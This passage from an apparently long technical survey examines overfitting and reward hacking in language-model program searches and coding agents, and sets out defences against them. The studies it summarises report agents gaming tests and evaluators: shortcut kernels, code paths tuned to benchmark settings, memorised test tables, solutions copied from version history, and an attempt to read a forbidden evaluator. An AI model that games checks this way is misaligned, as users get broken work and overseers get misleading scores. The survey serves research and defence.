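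The researchers based this feedback on only 30% of the scenarios to reduce overfitting. On the full set, the best program's average cost savings were 6% higher than those of the best published method. The full set presumably included the scenarios used in the search, so this is only partly a hidden score.

*MoMHa* (2026) directly compares levels of feedback in a search over harnesses, the instructions and code that surround a language model. The most detailed feedback worked best. On a text-classification task, the best accuracy during the search was 41.0% with scores only and 57.0% with a full record of what happened on each example. Adding a written summary to the scores lowered accuracy to 34.9%, perhaps because the summary left out which step had failed. These are visible scores, so some of the 16-point gain from full records could come from fitting the examples.

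*Evo-Harness* (2026) reports mixed results for detailed error messages. On CL-Bench, a harness that evolved with them had a pass rate of 34.02%, compared with 29.86% for one that evolved with only pass or fail. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, the pass-or-fail harness did slightly better, at 67.33% compared with 67.00%. The paper suggests that detailed messages may tie a harness too closely to particular failures. But the difference on SWE-bench Lite is a single bug, which is very weak evidence for this explanation.

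### Visible and hidden tests in program repair

Researchers in program repair studied visible and hidden tests long before language models could write useful patches. A repair tool changes a faulty program until it passes a set of visible tests, and researchers can then check the patch with tests the tool never saw. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) found that the median patch from two tools of the time passed every visible test but only 75% of an independent set.

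Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) revisited the question in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, using two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and 449 bug reports from real Python projects. For each report, a system called Agentless wrote a patch, and another system, e-Otter++, wrote a visible test meant to reproduce the bug. The benchmark's own tests stayed hidden. A patch counted as overfitting if it passed the visible test but failed the hidden ones.

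Among patches that passed the visible test, 50 of Claude's 229 (21.8%) and 58 of GPT-4o's 176 (33.0%) failed the hidden tests. Agentless had not seen the tests from e-Otter++ when it wrote these patches, so these first rates mostly reflect tests too weak to reject wrong patches, rather than models fitting their code to the tests.

The next step did give the models that opportunity. If a bug's visible test had not gone from failing to passing, the model received the test, the error logs and hints such as the line probably at fault. It could then revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. With Claude, this produced 22 more patches that passed their visible tests, but 14 or 15 of them failed the hidden ones (the paper gives both figures). The overall overfitting rate rose from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o.

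For Claude, 22 patches therefore newly passed the visible tests, while the number of bugs actually fixed rose by only four. Seven refined patches passed the hidden tests, but one of them had already passed before refinement, and refinement broke two other patches that had been correct.

In one case, the reported bug was that double quotes turned into single quotes. The refined patch called a text-replacement function three times, just to match the visible test's expected output. Overall, refinement still fixed more patches than it broke. The high failure rate among refined patches is probably because their bugs were harder than average.

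The researchers also tried hiding the test and the hints during refinement:

| What the model saw | Claude: passed the visible test | Claude: also passed the hidden tests | GPT-4o: passed the visible test | GPT-4o: also passed the hidden tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test and hints | 22 | 7 | 22 | 9 |
| Hints only | 18 | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| Neither | 14 | 6 | 16 | 5 |

Hiding the test from the models led to fewer visible successes, but the share of those that failed the hidden tests stayed between 57% and 72%, with no clear pattern. The models could apparently overfit even when they knew only that the patch didn't yet pass the test. But each row has so few patches that a moderate benefit from hiding the test could easily have gone unnoticed.

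In a final experiment, Ahmed and colleagues revealed the benchmark's own tests for each bug and hid only the tests for features that already worked. Among patches that passed the revealed tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's failed the hidden ones. These rates are much lower, partly because the revealed tests were better and partly because the hidden tests no longer checked whether the patch had fixed the bug.

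### An experiment with the evaluator's source code

Ai and colleagues tested a search that can read the whole evaluator. The task was to write a program that removes noise from a signal. The evaluator runs the program on five signals and combines several measures, such as how smooth the output is and how closely it follows the true signal. Each signal comes from a different family: a sine wave with a trend, a mixture of frequencies, a wave whose frequency changes, a series of steps, and a random walk. The signals never change, and anyone who reads the source code can reproduce them.

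The experiment covered three systems. In CORAL-1, one coding agent runs the whole search, from choosing which earlier program to build on to writing the next one. CORAL-4 uses four such agents that share notes, and reports the best result. In EvoTrias, the researchers' own system, coding agents only write programs, and a separate controller chooses which earlier ones to build on.

Each system ran three times with the evaluator exposed and three times with it protected. In the exposed runs, the prompts gave the location of the evaluator's code and encouraged the agents to read it. In the protected runs, the prompts forbade reading it and software blocked any attempt.

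The researchers then scored the final program from each run on the five original signals and on two new sets. One had 25 new signals from the same five families. The other had 20 signals from new distributions, including five new families and other kinds of noise. This set also varied the window size, which was always 20 in the original evaluator. Each figure in the table is the average of three runs.

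| System | Evaluator | Original signals | New signals, same families | New distributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORAL-1 | Exposed | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL-1 | Protected | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL-4 | Exposed | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL-4 | Protected | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Exposed | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Protected | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |
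| Average benefit of exposure | | 0.093 | 0.052 | 0.009 |

Over half of the visible benefit carried over to new signals from the same families, but almost none to new distributions. The exposed programs had an average gap of 0.083 between the original signals and the new distributions, made up of an instance term of 0.045 and a distribution term of 0.038. For the protected programs, the instance term was 0.004 and the distribution term was −0.006.

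The protected programs also serve as a control. Their average scores on the three sets were almost the same, so the new signals were not much harder in general. Such a small gap is striking because the searches had scored every candidate on the same five signals.

The averages hide large differences between the systems. CORAL-1 kept a gain of 0.066 on the new distributions, while CORAL-4 and EvoTrias each lost 0.020. CORAL-1 had the lowest scores without exposure, so it may have had the most to learn about the task from the source code.

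Three runs per setting are too few to settle such differences. In another experiment in the same paper, three protected EvoTrias runs averaged 0.760 on the original signals, compared with 0.733 here, and that difference of 0.027 is larger than the 0.020 loss. Three CORAL-1 runs elsewhere in the paper had a standard deviation of 0.059, so even CORAL-1's gain on the new distributions is uncertain. The gain on the original signals is more convincing because it was at least 0.070 for every system.

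These results support exposing the evaluator when a user's future signals will come from the same five families. All three systems produced better programs for such signals when they could read the evaluator, although EvoTrias gained only 0.013. The user would still need to test the program on new signals to find out how good it is, because the visible score would be too high.

The source code contains both the scoring rule and the test signals, so agents that could read it saw both. Ai and colleagues expected the scoring rule to help the agents improve their algorithms and the fixed signals to encourage overfitting. To test that directly, they would have needed a third setting in which the agents could read the scoring rule but not the code that generates the signals.

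### What the programs did with the information

The researchers published parts of two of the programs. The first, from an exposed CORAL-1 run, measures features of the input, uses them to assign the signal to one of the five families, and applies a filter for that family. According to a comment in the code, the settings were "Tuned per signal type against the grader's fixed seeds". The program barely smooths signals with fewer than 500 points, because the evaluator has no signals that short. At least one signal from the new distributions had fewer than 500 points.

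The second, from a protected EvoTrias run, uses the same method for every signal. It estimates from the input how strong the noise is and how quickly the underlying signal changes, and adjusts the smoothing to suit.

| Program | Original signals | New signals, same families | New distributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed, CORAL-1 | 0.809 | 0.784 | 0.688 |
| Protected, EvoTrias | 0.719 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

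The two programs' ranking reverses only on the new distributions. Guessing the family still works for new signals from a family already seen. Because the programs come from different systems, the comparison illustrates how overfitting can happen but does not measure the effect of exposure.

The CORAL-1 program also copies the last value of the noisy input into its output, which sets one of the penalties in the score to zero. All three sets of signals use the same scoring rule, so this trick can raise the score on all of them. Some of the benefit that carried over may therefore come from such tricks rather than better filtering. The experiment can't show how much, because it had no independent measure of filtering quality.

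Ai and colleagues repeated the comparison on circle packing, where exposing the evaluator changed the score by less than 1%. Such a small change is consistent with the task having a single known input, but there was also little room for improvement. In the paper's main results, which also used a protected evaluator, all three systems came within about 0.5% of the best score any system reached.

### Keeping the evaluator private

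Many searches expose the evaluator by default. Ai and colleagues examined the September 2026 versions of the public code for the systems they compared with EvoTrias. EvoX and a similar system, AdaEvolve, put the evaluator's source into prompts that ask a model for new search directions. CORAL keeps answer keys in a private folder but gives every agent a readable copy of the scoring code and invites the agent to read it. OpenEvolve did not pass on the source in the settings they used, but nothing prevented it from doing so. The researchers blocked all of this access for their main comparison.

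EvoTrias gives its agents a public description of the task, which covers the objective, the constraints and the meaning of each metric. Otherwise, they see only the results that the evaluator returns. Where a benchmark allows it, the evaluator runs as a separate service, so the agents cannot access its files.

EvoTrias also checks every action before an agent carries it out. It blocks attempts to open the evaluator's files and allows only a few shell commands, such as the one that starts an evaluation. In one circle-packing run, an agent tried to open the evaluator's code even though its prompt forbade this, and the check stopped it.

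Checks on an agent's actions don't cover everything, because the evaluator also runs the agent's program, and the program's output can carry information back to the agent. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restricts this output by returning only the metrics after a successful evaluation. After a crash, the system returns the type and location of the error but withholds printed text and the full error message.

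An agent can still test its programs when the evaluator's instances are hidden. In AgenticEvolve, the task description states how the evaluator generates its instances, so the agent can generate its own and experiment on them before it submits a program. Peng and colleagues tested this on online bin packing with three language models and five runs per model. On OR1, which the search had not used, the evolved rules needed on average 2.9% to 4.1% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, depending on the model. When the researchers switched the experiments off, the rules needed 5.1% to 5.6% more bins than the bound, close to the 5.3% for FunSearch's rule.

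These packing runs took place before the researchers restricted the error messages. Peng and colleagues audited the runs for attempts to infer the hidden instances and found none that had succeeded.

An agent that generates its own instances can test a program on far more than the evaluator holds, so it has less reason to fit any particular one. But the method depends on an accurate description of where the inputs come from. OR1's item sizes follow the distribution given in the task description, so the result doesn't show how these rules would do on other distributions.

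## High scores earned without doing the task

Hiding the instances doesn't help if the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing. GenProg, a program-repair system that predates large language models, once had to produce code that sorts a list. The evaluator checked only that the output was in order, and the search returned a program that always output an empty list. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) call this perhaps the first recorded case of reward hacking in programming.

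Evaluator exploitation means earning a high score through a flaw in the evaluator, without doing the intended task. Researchers often use "reward hacking" for both this and overfitting to visible tests, although the two need different remedies.

### Why more test cases do not help

An empty list is always in order, so GenProg's program would have had a perfect score on any number of test lists. The instance term of the gap shrinks as the number of instances grows, but the scoring-rule term doesn't depend on that number. More instances can also make the wrong choice more certain. If a program that does the task averages 95% and the exploit always scores 100%, the program that does the task might occasionally rank first on a small, noisy test but never on a large one.

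KernelBench, the set of GPU tasks on which Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking, had two kinds of flaws. It scores a kernel by its speedup over the same operation in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the evaluator timed PyTorch with TF32 switched off. TF32 is a feature that makes matrix multiplication much faster on recent Nvidia processors, at slightly lower precision, and users can switch it on with one line of code. A kernel that used TF32 therefore looked fast on any matrix, though it might be no faster than PyTorch with TF32 on. The only fix was to time PyTorch with it on.

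The second flaw was in the inputs, which were all random numbers between 0 and 1. One task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the size used in the test. The kernel passed the correctness check with a measured speedup of 374 times. More inputs from the same generator would not have exposed the problem, because none of them are negative, and neither would inputs of other sizes, because the kernel computed ReLU correctly for those. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes fixed and multiplied the values by 3, 0.01 and −1.

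They tested seven models and used the fastest correct kernel out of five for each task. With both corrections, the average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best model, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. The new baseline alone affected 21.2% of the tasks, the new inputs alone 11.6%, and both together 2.4%. On tasks that chain several operations, the new baseline lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs lowered it further to 0.85.

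Flaws like these can account for much of what a search appears to achieve. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speedup of 3.13 times from an evolutionary search on 200 KernelBench tasks. Without the tasks known to have flaws, the average was 1.49 times. Some of the kernels that exploited flaws had apparent speedups of 50 to 120 times, and a few such results can dominate an average.

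### How a search finds flaws that nobody pointed out

GenProg used no language model and had no information about how its programs were scored. It varied programs and kept the ones that scored well, which is enough to find a flaw in the scoring if some variants happen to exploit it. If each variant independently has probability p of exploiting the flaw, the chance that at least one of N variants does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a thousand, 3,000 variants give a 95% chance. Once a variant exploits the flaw, it has the top score, so the search keeps it and builds new programs from it.

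A model that reasons about its score can greatly increase p, the chance that a given proposal contains an exploit. If p is one in twenty, 60 proposals give a 95% chance of at least one exploit. Such a model could also write an exploit that needs several changes at once, each useless alone, which step-by-step selection would rarely find. But a model that recognises a shortcut as unwanted may decline to propose it, which lowers p.

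Recent models differ widely in how often they break a benchmark's rules. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 runs in which an agent had passed a benchmark task. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents change code in real software projects, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, on a matched set of 49 tasks. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, the share was 67% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% of 104 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol to none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. In many violations, the agent looked up the reference solution in the project's version history. Access to that history and to the internet varied between runs, which may explain part of the change. The study also tested single agents rather than program searches,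 where even a rare exploit can come to dominate the search once it has the top score.

### Kernels tuned to the benchmark's settings

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) looked for this kind of behaviour in an ordinary search. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked separately on 22 tasks, and nobody asked them to game the score. The tasks were to write kernels in Metal, Apple's language for programming graphics processors. Ten came from scientific computing (Metal-Sci) and twelve from cryptography (Metal-ZK).

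The search kept one current kernel. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model proposed a revision, which replaced the current kernel only if its visible score was higher. The evaluator computed this score by running the kernel on a few configurations, usually three, that set things like the problem size or the prime number used for arithmetic. The score was the geometric mean of the kernel's speeds, each measured as a fraction of what the hardware allows, or zero if any result was wrong. The model saw the speed and correctness for each of these configurations. One more configuration stayed hidden until the end, when the evaluator ran the final kernel on it once.

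In 53 of the 65 completed searches, the final kernel's visible score was at least 1.05 times that of the starting kernel. Sixteen of these 53 kernels (30%) did not reach that ratio on the hidden configuration. Two gave wrong results there, ten ran slower than the starting kernel, and four ran at about the same speed.

Gallego distinguishes four modes of failure:

| Mode | What the winning kernel does | Example | Visible speedup | Hidden speedup |
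| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Runs fast on the tested settings and is correct but slow on others | Opus 4.7, a step in a proof protocol | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| B | Gives wrong results in code that the visible tests never run | Opus 4.7, a statistical sampler | 10.6 | Wrong result |
| C | Has a special path for the hidden configuration, which the task description disclosed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a hash function | 10.4 | 15.7 |
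| D | Uses a method that suits the statistics of the tested data | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting points into buckets | 6.87 | 1.02 |

Gallego treats modes A to C as gaming and mode D as overfitting. Of the sixteen failures, nine were in mode A, two in B and three in D. The other two were benign. In one, a wave simulation, the starting kernel already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit on the hidden configuration, which left no room for a real improvement to show. The 30% figure understates the gaming because it counts four mode C kernels as successes, since they passed the hidden test.

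Most of the mode-A kernels still do the task, only slowly, so they fall somewhere between overfitting and evaluator exploitation. A wider choice of visible configurations would have exposed many of them, but not GenProg's empty list. In mode B, one more visible value would have been enough to expose the failure. *Metal-Sci* (2026), Gallego's earlier paper on the first ten tasks, reports that Opus wrote separate code for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and got wrong results at the hidden value of 24. Gemini kept a general version for all other values and passed.

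Some of the models' explanations mention the benchmark. In the proof-protocol task, every visible configuration had a parameter d equal to 2, and Opus called its fast path for d = 2 "the benchmark case". The instructions forbade building such values into the compiled code, so Opus's kernel read d while running, as required, and then branched on it.

Selection can also produce failures without such reasoning. For a multiplication task, Opus rewrote a shared routine, which made the kernel 2.10 times as fast in the visible tests. The hidden configuration uses the routine five times as often per thread, which overloads the processor's fastest memory, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the original speed. Opus never mentioned that configuration in ten rounds. A code scan would have flagged the kernels that explicitly check for particular settings, but this kernel had no such branch.

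The study used one type of chip and a single search for each pair of task and model. Even if the 53 results were independent, a 95% interval around the 30% would run from about 20% to 44%. Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches. The new proof-protocol kernel had no branch on d but was again slower on the hidden configuration (0.89), and the multiplication search found no improvement this time. The sorting into modes also depends partly on judgement. A language model sorted the cases and the author reviewed them. A second model, working independently, assigned the same mode in 15 of 21 cases.

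### Hidden settings that a model can guess

The disclosures behind mode C were accidental and appeared in three task descriptions. Gallego reran those tasks with all three models, with and without the disclosure. With it, four of the nine winners had a special path for the hidden configuration. Without it, those four paths disappeared, and GPT-5.5's speedup on the hidden configuration of one task fell from 2.31 to 0.68. The number of passes hardly changed, at seven with the disclosure and eight without.

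One kernel had a code path for the hidden setting even though the description no longer named it. GPT-5.5 had covered several output widths for a hash function, including the hidden width of 32 bytes, which is a common standard. It tuned all of them, so its good result was genuine. But hiding a value gives little protection when the value is on a short public list, as are the few prime numbers in common cryptographic standards.

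Gallego advises hiding a value that the model can't look up or enumerate. If the hidden size is one of 100,000 equally likely values, a kernel with special paths for ten named sizes has a one in 10,000 chance of covering it. Two of the size tests caught mode-A kernels because the models had prepared for powers of two, and the hidden sizes, 192 and 1,536, were not powers of two.

An unpredictable size doesn't protect against mode D, because those kernels don't check for particular values. In the bucket task, changing the distribution of the data exposed the weakness. The visible data spread points evenly over the buckets, while the hidden data sent about 38% of them to a single bucket. The hidden test must also measure speed, because eight of the nine mode-A kernels gave correct results on the hidden configuration but ran more slowly than the starting kernel.

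### Hidden tests, judges and file checks

EvilGenie, a benchmark from Gabor and colleagues, compares three ways of detecting reward hacking: running held-out tests, checking whether the agent changed the test files, and having language models judge the finished program. It uses 154 hard programming-contest problems. For each, a coding agent works in a folder that contains the problem, most of the test cases and the script that runs them, so it can copy the expected answers into its program or edit the tests. The held-out tests are a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. People then reviewed every flagged case.

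Nine problems had faulty tests, such as tests that accept only one of several valid answers. On the other 145, nine programs from the three main agents passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Four of these were genuine attempts at the task that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Claude Code also wrote six programs for these 145 problems that passed the visible tests with a heuristic, meaning a partial solution that happens to work on many inputs, and three of the six passed the hidden tests too.

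The hidden cases were a random part of the same test suite, so they could reveal only the instance term of the gap. One of Claude Code's heuristics solved small inputs properly and printed 0 for all larger ones. If nearly all the larger cases in a suite have the answer 0, such a program will usually pass the hidden ones too.

The file check flagged six cases, all involving Gemini CLI, and all six submitted programs were correct. The model judges did best. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and two other models made no mistakes. But the comparison included only 12 true cases, and the researchers assumed that most unflagged programs were legitimate, so a trick that every method missed could have gone uncounted.

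Later studies found larger gaps with a different kind of hidden test. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features, as real use would. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but with Claude Code the pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on the search method. Instead of a working compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. More capable models had smaller gaps, and longer searches did not reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it must come from ordinary bugs in how the features work together.

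Judges did worse in later studies than in EvilGenie. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 artificial coding sessions, about half of which contained a hack meant to be hard to spot. The best judge's detection score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. In *BenchShield* (2026), a judge that read only the task, the agent's actions and the reported outcome did worse than a coin toss, classifying about 36% of 40 sessions correctly.

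The difference probably comes from what the judge has to read. A contest solution is one short file in which copied answers are easy to see. In a long session, the judge may need to know what the evaluator received and which files it used. Luo and colleagues first scanned each session for suspicious commands, then gave a judge the results along with the agent's work and the evaluator's output, and had a second judge challenge the verdict. This procedure matched the human reviewers on all 31 sessions where the two reviewers agreed. They disagreed on another eight, so its accuracy on harder cases is less clear.

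### When a judge's opinion is part of the score

In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, Brown, He and colleagues (2025) used a judge during the search instead of afterwards. They had OpenEvolve write programs that compute bijections between pairs of sets from combinatorics. A bijection matches each object in one set with exactly one object in the other. Their evaluator ran each program on all objects of a small size and measured how many outputs were valid, how many were distinct, and how much of the second set they covered.

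Some programs listed both sets and matched their objects in order. This gets full marks at every size, but a mathematician learns nothing from it. Brown and colleagues forbade it in the prompt and instructed a language-model judge to give such programs zero. In another task, the search then found a program that looked through all possible paths for one with the required property. It got a nearly perfect score but was just as useless for understanding the problem.

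The judge also rated how simple and natural each program was, and its ratings counted towards the final score. When the researchers had the same model rate the same program repeatedly, the ratings ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. If such a rating makes up 30% of the score, luck alone can move a program by 30 points out of 100. A lower weight reduces the noise but also the penalty for cheating, and the researchers found no good compromise. They concluded that judges would work better as filters that remove cheating programs, while ordinary code computes the score.

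A filter keeps the judge's noise out of the ranking of the programs it admits, but Brown and colleagues did not test one. A filter would also make mistakes, and a search can produce many variants of the same trick. If the judge misses a trick one time in five and its misses are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten variants gets past it. Brown and colleagues also want an expert to check the top programs from time to time, which could catch cheating programs that the filter admits.

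Lange and colleagues used judges more safely in their kernel search, to filter kernels before testing them. Three judges checked for different kinds of error, with accuracies between 73% and 82%, and the search ran only the four most promising of every eight kernels. A faulty kernel that got past the judges still had to pass tests on the processor, so letting one through mostly wasted time.

### Google's advice for AlphaEvolve

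Google now offers AlphaEvolve to customers, who write their own evaluators. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* tells them to make correctness a pass-or-fail gate, so that a wrong program gets a failing score however fast it is. It calls this "the primary defense against the agent gaming your metric". It also advises against using a model's ratings directly as the score, because they are slow, noisy and easy to exploit. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* adds several checks. Each one catches some flaws and misses others:

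| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness as a gate | Fast programs that are wrong on the tested inputs | Programs that are wrong elsewhere, such as the ReLU shortcut |
| Deterministic scoring with fixed random seeds | High scores due to a lucky draw or a noisy rating | Programs fitted to the fixed inputs |
| Held-out data for the winners | Memorised answers and special paths for known settings | Any flaw that the hidden test shares |
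| Running a program twice on the same input | Outputs that change at random | Shortcuts that always give the same output |
| A check for implausibly short running times | Stored answers | Shortcuts that save a believable amount of time |
| Scoring code hidden from the model | Flaws that a model would find by reading | Flaws that the search finds by trial and error |

Fixed seeds help to compare programs fairly, but they also make it easier for a search to tune a program to the test inputs, as happened with the noise-removal program. Kernel evaluators often use fresh inputs for this reason. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes agents that hid work from the timer, reused results from earlier repetitions or interfered with the test environment. Its evaluator checks correctness on several random inputs and clears the processor's cache before each timed run. An evaluator can combine fixed and fresh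 inputs by giving all the candidates in a round the same inputs and changing them between rounds.

The gate also conflicts with another page of the same guidance. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, which gives the search a signal that a program is nearly right. A program that passes four of five tests, for example, scores 0.8. If speed also counts, a fast program with one wrong answer might outrank a slower one with none. One way to keep both the gate and partial credit is to cap partial credit below the score of every correct program.

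A gate catches only the failures it tests for. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a kernel search that reruns new best kernels on sizes outside the benchmark and on extreme inputs, and 95.9% of those it checked passed. This figure isn't comparable to the 70% in Gallego's study, because *CompoundingKernel* describes its check as a test of robustness, not speed, and most of Gallego's failures were correct kernels that had become slow.

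The program that matches two lists in order would pass every check in the table. It is correct at all sizes, gives the same output each time and uses no information about the scoring code. Someone has to notice a flaw in the scoring rule itself before they can follow Google's advice to change the rule, for example by lowering the weight of a component that the search optimizes at the expense of the others.

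Agents can find some of these exploits in advance. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier system in which one agent attacks an evaluator, another repairs it, and a third confirms that legitimate solutions still pass. On KernelBench, the system reduced the success rate of attacks from 62% to zero, though this covers only the attacks it tried. When Luo and colleagues repaired other benchmarks themselves, they found that closing one route to a hidden solution could leave another open, so they also ran new agents on each repaired task.

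## Detecting the gap by scoring programs again

The direct way to measure the gap is to score the finished program on instances that the search never used. Pelleriti and colleagues did this for many searches using EvoTrace, a dataset they released in May 2026. It contains 121 runs of four search frameworks on six mathematical tasks and the ten contest problems in ALE-Bench's lite version. Each run had 100 iterations and used one of five language models.

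### Private scores in EvoTrace

For the contest problems, the researchers took every program that had set a new public record during a run and scored it on the private cases. They then compared the starting program with the final public winner. The unit is AtCoder's "performance", which ALE-Bench calculates from a program's rank among the human entrants and which usually lies between 0 and 3,500. The counts cover 30 pairs of framework and problem:

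| Framework | Pairs | Public and private both rose | Private fell by up to 200 points | Private fell by more than 200 | Private did not change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 12 |

The private score was as likely to fall as to rise. Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four frameworks overfit on at least 30% of their problems, but by these counts three did. Their list of individual changes also has 35 entries instead of 30. Given these discrepancies, small differences between the frameworks mean little.

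The 12 unchanged results are neither successes nor overfitting. Performance depends only on rank, so it stays the same if a program's private score improves by too little to overtake anyone. EvoX had no successes in eight results, but five were unchanged and the three losses were of 1, 3 and 45 points.

The problem seemed to matter more than the framework. On contest 027, ShinkaEvolve gained points and the other three frameworks lost points.

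### Were the largest drops failures to run?

Five changes are far larger than the others. They include OpenEvolve's gain of 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve's loss of 1,610 on contest 024, and OpenEvolve's loss of 1,995 on contest 046. Pelleriti and colleagues count both losses as severe overfitting, but they do not report whether the programs timed out or produced invalid output.

Judging by the numbers, some programs seem to have failed in this way. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the private performance of starting programs from ALE-Agent. They ran OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX through SkyDiscover, which EvoTrace is also built on, so these frameworks probably started from the same programs in both studies.

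| Problem | Framework | Change in EvoTrace | Usual performance of the starting program | Usual performance minus the size of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contest 015 | ShinkaEvolve | +2,194 | 2,405 | 211 |
| Contest 024 | OpenEvolve | +1,606 | 1,977 | 371 |
| Contest 024 | ShinkaEvolve | −1,610 | 1,977 | 367 |
| Contest 026 | OpenEvolve | +1,735 | 1,981 | 246 |
| Contest 046 | OpenEvolve | −1,995 | 2,153 | 158 |

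A program that usually earns 1,977 points and loses 1,610 is left with 367, and only about 4% of human results are below 400. The gains also look odd, since adding 2,194 points to 2,405 would give 4,599, far above the normal range. It is more likely that the starting program failed when the researchers scored it again and that the winner worked. All five changes fit this explanation, with one program performing at about the usual level and the other near the bottom of the table. If so, three of the nine apparent successes are as misleading as two of the three severe losses. This is an inference, and confirming it would require running the programs again.

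A small fault can cause such a collapse. In contest 006, whose rules Imajuku and colleagues reproduce, one failed case reduces the whole submission's score to zero. A program that fails on 1% of cases would get through five public cases without a failure 95% of the time, but through 150 private cases only 22% of the time. ALE-Bench also measures running time as the longer of elapsed time and processor time, so a busy machine can push a program over the time limit.

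One edit in EvoTrace shows that failures of this kind occurred during the searches. On contest 027, a change that made the program faster raised its public score by about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. That is almost exactly 2⁶³, the limit for a 64-bit integer, so the evaluator had presumably given the previous version the worst possible score for failing.

Small changes in score also need to be interpreted with caution. Lange and colleagues give ALE-Agent's program for contest 039 a performance of 2,880, while the starting program in the Organon study averaged 2,847 over three evaluations. If these are the same program, rerunning it can account for ShinkaEvolve's loss of 32 points on that contest.

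### How much of the progress was tuning

Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model sort the edits into nine types, with several labels allowed per edit. On a sample of 200 edits, its labels exactly matched a human reader's 74.5% of the time. The most common type was constant tuning, which changes only numbers in the code.

Other types of edit were more likely to raise the score. Edits that made the code faster or replaced a core part of the algorithm had about 1.6 times the odds of an improvement compared with other edits. Edits that added or removed an external library had 3.6 times the odds, although the language model identified this type least reliably.

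Some of the tuning restored code that earlier edits had deleted. In one run, the search changed the cooling rate of a simulated-annealing program from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old line a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it again. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

To find out how much tuning alone could improve programs, the researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs. A language model chose up to eight constants in each program and a range for each. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the scores so far to decide which values to try next, then searched those ranges with 24 evaluations. This tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs.

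For 15 of the programs, the researchers compared the tuned version with the final best program from the same run. The tuned version did at least as well in 13 cases. The largest difference was on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle. The search reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an intermediate program raised the score to 0.886.

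These comparisons concern mathematical tasks, where the later iterations often achieved little that a short tuning run could not. If a program only has to handle one fixed input, this matters only for efficiency. Tuned constants are a greater concern when the program must also handle new inputs. Pelleriti and colleagues did not break down the private scores by type of edit, so we can't tell from their results whether tuning caused any of the losses on the contest problems.

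### A procedure for finding the cause

A fall in the private score can have several causes. Scoring the starting program and the winner a few more times can narrow them down:

1. Run both programs again on the visible instances. Count crashes, timeouts and invalid outputs separately from low scores.
2. Run both on fresh instances from the same source.
3. Run both on shifted instances, which should resemble the inputs the program will meet in use.
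4. Keep the instances from step 3 and check the scoring rule, for example with an independently written checker or by having an expert read the code and the outputs.

The winner's lead over the starting program is the number to follow. If both programs' scores fall, as with the fishing maps of AHC 039, the new instances are usually harder, but a fall in the lead needs another explanation.

| What happens | Most likely cause |
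| --- | --- |
| The lead shrinks when both programs run again on the visible instances | Random variation in the programs or in the measurements |
| Both scores fall on fresh instances, but the lead stays the same | The visible instances were easy |
| The lead shrinks on fresh instances from the same source | Selection of a lucky program, or overfitting through repeated use of the instances |
| The lead survives on fresh instances but shrinks on shifted ones | The winner is specialised to the visible distribution |
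| The winner scores normally on most instances and fails completely on a few | Timeouts, crashes or invalid output |
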